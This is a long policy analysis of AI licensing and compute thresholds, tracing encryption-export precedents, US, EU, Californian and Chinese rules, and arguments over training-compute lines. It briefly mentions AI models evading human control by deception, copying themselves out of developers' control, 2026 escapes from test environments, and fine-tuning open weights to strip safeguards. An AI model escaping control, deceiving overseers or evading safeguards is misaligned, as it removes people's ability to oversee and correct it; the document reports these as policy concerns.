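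A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in a little over nine days. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it about 10²⁰ years.

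Key length was therefore a much better measure than MTOPS. Officials could take it straight from the design and use it to judge how much work an eavesdropper faced, as long as the software had no other weakness. In 1995 two Berkeley students found such a weakness in Netscape's browser, which chose its secret numbers so predictably that they could quickly work out even its 128-bit keys. When software was well made, though, a government could read messages encrypted with 40-bit keys but not 128-bit keys.

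The control failed anyway, because strong encryption was easy to copy and foreigners could write it themselves. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By 1999 companies in dozens of other countries were selling encryption products. Like enriched uranium, encryption could be measured precisely, but it was much easier to produce.

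In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The new rules treated putting encryption source code on a website that foreigners could open as an export, but not printing the same code in a book. Volunteers in Europe then scanned a printed edition of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program.

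In January 2000 the government dropped the limit for most purposes. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers in nearly every country after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government. For years, the controls had meant that the browsers most people outside North America used had weak encryption by default. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

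### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to show that the coverage test was absurd. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which are common routines that reduce any data to a short code of fixed length. Snuffle's source code, which filled less than four printed pages, turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper about it, or even a set of instructions in English. After he sued, the department dropped its claim on the paper.

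In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two judges to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it even though it can also control a computer. The majority also held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that Bernstein had to get permission before he could speak, and that it lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

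The holding was narrow. The judges said that much software is surely not expressive, and they left open whether the First Amendment covers object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. They also noted that the government had not claimed that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and few can read it. That description fits people who download an AI model's weights better than it fits Bernstein's academic readers.

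The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the rules, and the court sent the case back to the district judge. In 2003 she held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought the other main case because he wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A district court ruled in 1998 that such code was too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. In April 2000 a federal appeals court unanimously disagreed, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. They did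 not strike down the export rules, which had since been relaxed, and sent the case back to the district court to reconsider under the new version.

These cases give a programmer a fair argument against needing a licence to publish source code, especially when the official who grants it has unlimited discretion. They offer little guidance on whether a government can control a finished product, such as a model's weights. The Commerce Department extended export controls to some weights in January 2025 but withdrew the rule within months.

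### Licensing AI models

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these precedents to two policies. One is a licensing scheme under which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it online. The other is a power to classify AI research, modelled on the rule for nuclear secrets. Alex Mark was a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. They consider both policies sound and mainly advise on how to write them so that judges will uphold them.

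Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect some parts of a model and not others. People write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them with colleagues, so those probably count as speech. Weights probably don't, because nobody discusses a trillion numbers individually, and they serve to instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they think the *Bernstein* judges declined to protect, but the judges expressed no opinion on object code. The conclusion about weights may well be right, but a researcher who published weights for others to study would have a better case than Mark and Scher allow.

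An AI model has no speech rights of its own, but a person who uses one to write an essay is probably speaking through it, as through any other tool. A licence that restricts what a model can write may therefore restrict its users' speech.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies and to design the licence accordingly. The law would need to set clear standards for approval, require a prompt decision, give applicants access to a court and make the government justify any refusal. The encryption rules of the 1990s failed to do the first three. A licensing law that let officials reject a model as "contrary to the national interest", with no deadline for deciding, would repeat the first two failures.

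The safety tests raise a harder problem because a judge could see them as regulating either what a system does or what it says. If a judge sees them as rules about what a system does, the government has to show only that they serve an important interest, and Mark and Scher think that preventing an AI disaster would easily qualify. They point out that courts have upheld many restrictions based on software's function, and have upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. But the result of a test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon depends on the content of the model's answers. A judge might therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary.

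The choice of threat could decide whether a law survives in court. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that Congress could forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in resolving conflicts peacefully, and it did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think that a rule against AI help with biological weapons would fit this precedent, while some judges may find loss of control too abstract. A legislature equally worried about both threats would do well to write separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

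No federal agency has the power to run such a scheme, so Congress would have to create it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Mark and Scher also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, because its purpose is to obtain scarce goods, and model weights that anyone can copy are not scarce.

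Ordinary rulemaking could take too long even with a clear statute. An important rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment (or 180 if it is complex), and another 90 days in final review. Mark and Scher say that approval of a new standard form for developers can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the usual review and comment. But the 1990s computer controls show the risk of acting quickly on an industry's claims about its own market, which public comment gives outsiders a chance to correct.

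Mark and Scher worry less about the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal treatment, which also bind the federal government through the Fifth. There is no fundamental right to develop technology, so an economic regulation needs only a rational basis. A developer could complain of unequal treatment if the agency singled it out without a reason, so officials should record why they refused each licence. Companies should know at what stage of development they acquire a right to a licence, and licences should expire unless renewed. The agency would normally have to hold a hearing before revoking a licence, though in an emergency it could probably revoke the licence first, just as officials may seize diseased food before a hearing.

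Mark and Scher set aside the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but note that it might entitle a developer to compensation for a model it could not release. The clause would matter even more under state custody, because a government that removed weights from a company's control could face a very large claim.

### Classifying AI research

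A power to classify private research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research fully and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Labelling a paper secret would not by itself violate anyone's rights, but a court order against publishing it would be a classic prior restraint. To get one, the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to prove this in the Pentagon Papers case. Its one success, against *The Progressive*, concerned a weapon whose effects everybody knew.

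In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The escapes from test environments in 2026 would give the government's lawyers more evidence to show a judge, but not evidence of irreparable damage on that scale. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on research and would limit classification to dangers that meet the court's standard. A method for getting a model to design a pathogen might qualify. A cheaper way to train models in general probably would not, though it could do more to help new developers build dangerous systems.

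Scientists can also keep secrets without being ordered to. Mark and Scher write that in 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Szilard's group could keep the result secret because few people worked in the field and most of them feared the same enemy.

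A state that took custody of AI could also make secrecy agreements a condition of access, which would avoid much of the constitutional difficulty. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in 1980, in a case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency. Snepp had to give up his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information.

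## Licensing proposals and the training-compute line, 2023 to 2024

The idea of licensing AI models reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license AI work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control.

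Altman's phrase "scale of capabilities" did not distinguish between two tests for coverage, one based on a model's size and the other on what it can do. When senators asked where the line should be, he said a threshold based on the amount of computation would be the easiest to write. He would have preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Montgomery wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

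Senators of both parties supported the idea of an agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models, but Congress never enacted it. By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

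### The case for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months after the hearing, made the fullest early argument for licensing. Its 24 contributors included academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that would have needed the licences.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of finished products would not be enough: a developer may not discover what a model can do until after training it, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model for less than $600 to try to recreate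 ChatGPT, though later work found that such copies fell short of the original.

Anderljung and colleagues considered licences at two stages. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval, with the developer having to show that a model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use one privately without releasing it. As precedents they cited experimental aircraft, which need a certificate before a test flight, and the American programme for dangerous pathogens, which requires laboratories holding listed pathogens to register, assess the people who have access and accept inspections. A licence modelled on the pathogen programme would be close to state custody, since a private laboratory may keep a listed pathogen only on the government's terms.

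The proposed response to a model depended on its assessed risk. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. If testers found nothing but remained unsure, the developer would limit who received the weights and watch for new dangers, perhaps for a year. A model with both dangerous and safe uses could be sold with identity checks on customers. If the risk was severe and nobody could reduce it with enough confidence, the developer would guard the model against theft and consider deleting it.

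Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, which they thought did not yet pose severe risks to public safety. Before licensing was introduced, they wanted evidence that models could cause large-scale harm and a finding that milder rules were inadequate. They would count a capability as dangerous only if it added significantly to what people could do without the model.

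"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defined frontier AI by the dangers a model *could* pose, because some precautions have to start before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. The definition left out narrow models, even dangerous ones, so a system built to find toxic molecules would be left to more targeted laws. The paper acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a statute.

### Why officials counted computation

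A statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself, and dangerous capability was hard to write down as one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule is sometimes not technically feasible. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that American drug approval was a poor comparison, partly because the product is hard to define. Unlike a drug, a model can change after its approval whenever somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools.

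Training compute avoided much of this trouble. A developer has to book the chips in advance, so it can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure roughly against cloud bills and electricity use. Among models built in similar ways, more compute had also fairly reliably produced more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, while outside estimates for the much more capable GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵.

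Because a run of that size cost tens of millions of dollars, a high threshold would also affect only a few rich companies and spare nearly every university and start-up. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with compute to identify the models worth examining, and later refining the test with other features. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter. The link between compute and danger has since weakened, but compute was probably the best test available in 2023.

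### How to estimate training compute

The rule of thumb, 6 × weights × training tokens, comes from counting the operations the computer performs for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations per weight, because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. To learn from the error, the computer calculates how much each weight contributed and passes the error back through the earlier layers. This takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per weight.

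Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 make convenient examples, because Meta published their sizes. The middle one had 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who doesn't know a model's size can estimate the same quantity from the hardware:

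training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved.

The two methods agree well for Falcon, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi with 40 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. The first method gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that Falcon's developer used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At their top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips could have done 6.2 × 10²³ operations in that time. The first method's figure is about 39 per cent of that maximum, which is ordinary for a large training run.

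The rule of thumb can overstate training compute when a model uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate, based on the 37 billion, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting every weight gives 6 × 10²⁵. Europe's threshold lies between the two, so an official who counted every weight would have wrongly placed the model above it.

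### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, combined a capability definition with numerical limits. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model still qualified if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users often find ways round them.

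The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and set temporary thresholds to apply until then. These covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. To reach the general threshold, Meta would have had to train Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 trillion tokens, well over twice what it used.

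The lower limit for biological models could cover models far below the general limit. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of the general limit but 22 times the biological one. However, a developer could have avoided the lower limit by adding enough ordinary text that biological sequences were no longer the main part of the training data.

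Companies with covered models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could support licensing, but even if they are right, it may have been enough for reporting requirements.

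Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre with fast connections. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of full speed. The government would therefore have known about most places where somebody could quickly train a covered model. Another provision directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks.

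The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office (The White House, 2025). Evo 2 came out about a month later. No federal compute threshold replaced the old one, although some states later adopted 10²⁶ operations in their own laws.

### The European Union's two lines

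The European Union put a compute threshold into legislation. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be one of the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is a tenth of Biden's, and it counts compute used for activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, as well as for the main training run. The European Commission said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

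Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the line by a factor of nearly four, while the 70-billion-weight model is below it. But the line is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a model above the line can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. This makes the European test more flexible than a simple limit, but it leaves hard cases to officials. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10²⁵, and the Commission must change it when necessary to keep up with the technology.

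The Act has lighter duties for general-purpose models below the line, and on 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset (some 17 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb). Falcon would pass this test. A model above the threshold may still not count if it can do only one narrow thing, and one below it may count if it has a wide range of abilities.

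The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they made them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, developers must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights and the machines that hold them. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

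A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ line or learning that it will. The developer can proceed without waiting for an answer, so this is registration with added duties rather than a licence. The extra duties end if the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model does not belong in the group.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. For Llama 3.1 405B, the modification would have to use almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule exempts small firms that adapt a model for their customers, but it also exempts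 almost anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The withdrawal power is the closest the Act comes to state control of a model, but it has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

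### California's test of compute and cost

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that added a cost threshold to the compute threshold. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

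Wiener added the cost test to reassure start-ups, but it would also have narrowed the law's coverage as computing prices fell. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $100 million only if each chip-hour cost more than about $1.23. Below that price, the law would no longer cover a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, even though the model would be just as capable.

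The bill addressed mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and withhold it from release if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would not have needed a licence, because the state would mostly have enforced these duties in court.

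Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict rules to large models even for basic tasks. The first objection was fair, as Evo 2 showed a few months later. The second was weaker, because a model that does something basic for one user can do something dangerous for another. California enacted a narrower law in 2025.

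This is how the four models compare with the Western thresholds, ignoring the dates on which each rule applied.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | EU general-purpose test | EU systemic-risk line | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 40 billion weights | 2.4 × 10²³ | Covered | Below | Below | Below |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Covered | Below | Below | Below |
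| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Above | Below | Below |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Large enough, but writes DNA and not language | Below | Above the biological limit | Below |

### China's rules on public services

China's rules addressed a different threat. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, effective that August. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not use a compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

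The measures mainly concern what the public will read and see. They forbid discrimination, false information, and content that encourages the overthrow of the state or damages national unity, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this works as a licence for public chatbots, because a company can't fully launch one until the regulator accepts the filing. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

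A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

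China has since added to the 2023 measures without replacing them. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a general article on AI research and risk monitoring. Under the 2023 measures, a small public chatbot may still face more scrutiny than a far more powerful model that a company keeps for its own research. That makes sense if a government is worried about public opinion, but rules meant to prevent theft of the weights or loss of control would need to cover the more powerful model.

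### Objections to licensing

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that governments could not enforce a licence to build advanced models. Criminals would ignore it, so officials would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller users, in every country. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost of training the language model Falcon at under $1 million, although at the highest chip price they give it would have been about $2.3 million.

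They concluded that a licence would provide a few years' delay at most. That could still be worthwhile if governments and companies used the time to prepare defences. Anderljung and colleagues similarly say that a model may become less risky as society gets better at managing what it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that licensing would make AI more dangerous by concentrating it in a few companies. If thousands of applications relied on one model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every employer's. The companies that ran the models would gain influence over public opinion and their own regulators. This argument conflicts to some extent with the argument that licensing could not be enforced, because an unenforceable law would not keep competitors out. But honest start-ups might obey the law while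 criminals ignored it, in which case the public would lose competition and gain little protection.

Tom Wheeler oversaw radio licensing as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he writes that the commission's more than three million radio licences came to protect the businesses that held them more than they protected the public. He writes that the licences shut out competitors and gave their holders economic power, which turned into political power.

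Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. His staff once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects people to adapt free open-weight models just as easily. Unlicensed AI may be even harder to police, since a pirate station has to broadcast a signal that officials can trace, while somebody running a model at home does not. The comparison is less convincing when applied to training the most advanced models, which nobody can do on a laptop.

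He supports the other two parts of Altman's proposal, a specialist agency and safety standards, but wants the standards to apply to every provider and to focus on harmful effects. His example is the Tickle Me Elmo doll, which had to meet the commission's limits on radio interference whatever its design. But a manufacturer must establish that a product meets those limits before selling it, so even this example involves an advance check. Checking afterwards may be enough for fraud or discrimination, but not for an engineered disease.

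Gregory Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the case for licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), published in *Lawfare* a month before Wheeler's article. He does not mention Narayanan and Kapoor, but his proposal addresses some of their objections. He suggests licences at up to three stages, for the data centre, the training and the release. Microsoft, for instance, might need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI might need one to train there and another to offer the models to customers. Inspectors would start with a small number of very large data centres, which is far easier than looking for everyone who might train a model.

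Smith agrees that a badly designed licence could entrench a handful of powerful companies, and wants to avoid excessive or overly complex rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help small developers comply. Most start-ups can't afford the chips for an enormous training run, and neither remedy would change that. A licence confined to such runs would therefore harm competition less than radio licensing did, at least until the cost fell.

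Licensing the largest data centres does not help with models that people can train or modify in small ones. Smith's plan also depends on testing a model well enough to decide whether to release it, and he said the science of doing so was in its infancy. Developers were still finding new abilities and safety problems in their models after release. In 2024, an official could have checked a data centre's physical security with some confidence, but would have had far less evidence for deciding whether the model inside was safe to sell.

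## Why training compute no longer separates dangerous models from the rest

Training compute was a reasonable way to identify dangerous models in 2023 because models trained with more of it were usually more capable. That is much less true when the models come from different years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

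| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Confidence in the estimate | Index score | Europe's 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 | Above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 | Above |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | Above |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 | Below |
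| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 | Below |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scored 20 points higher on an index of general ability, most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (150). It did about as well as Grok 4, whose estimated compute is over a hundred times larger, though that estimate is little better than a guess. The index doesn't measure danger, but if GPT-4 was capable enough to warrant Europe's extra duties, DeepSeek-V3.2 is too. The compute threshold for those duties covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2.

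### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model to the same standard with less computation, for example by cleaning the training text or improving the design of the network. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ,

and it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. At a threefold improvement each year, what took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.3 years.

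Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. By October 2026, a developer could have matched a model trained with that much compute and 2023 methods using 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, or 4.6 × 10²³ at the faster one. Both figures are below even the European threshold.

Sixfold is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind paid for. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. Then they assumed that

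capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

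The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a fourfold annual improvement from one family of Meta models alone and a twentyfold improvement from another, and they can't explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and at fiftyfold the compute needed would fall tenfold in only seven months. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. They also assumed, but could not test, that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

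The bottom of the range is hard to reconcile with the scores of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, though some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from sources the formula leaves out.

### Learning from a stronger model

One of those sources is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. This takes less compute because the stronger model has already found good answers.

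The model in the earlier example has 100 billion weights and took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Using it to write a trillion tokens of text takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and training a model with 10 billion weights on that text takes another 6 × 10²². Together, that is about 4 per cent of the compute used to train the larger model. The small model would not equal the larger one, but it could do much better than one would expect from its own training compute. European law counts the compute spent generating training data, but this corrects only a little of the error, because most of the relevant compute went into training the larger model.

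Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for this reason, so neither their sixfold figure nor the arithmetic above includes the effect of distillation.

### Capability added after training

A developer can also improve a model considerably after its main training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

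In 2024, training after the main run usually took about 1 per cent of the main run's compute, and Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count. European law includes it. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10²⁴ afterwards would therefore be above the threshold under European law, but below it if the count followed Heim and Koessler's recommendation.

From late 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. This produced "reasoning models", which write out long workings before they answer. Ho and colleagues report that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that frontier progress had almost doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, though the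 change began in April 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared. Their method raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulated cases, so the acceleration is likely but not certain.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, and that weakens the connection with training further, because some of a model's ability now depends on how long its user lets it run. Trying repeatedly helps too. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

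1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 500. For the model with 100 billion weights, 500 attempts of a thousand tokens each take 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a sixty-millionth of its training compute. In practice the gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user must also recognise which attempts succeeded. That is easy for a computer break-in, but checking a pathogen design is slow, so repeated attempts probably matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

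*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. It also cautions that the benefits level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, and the developer could not calculate it in advance.

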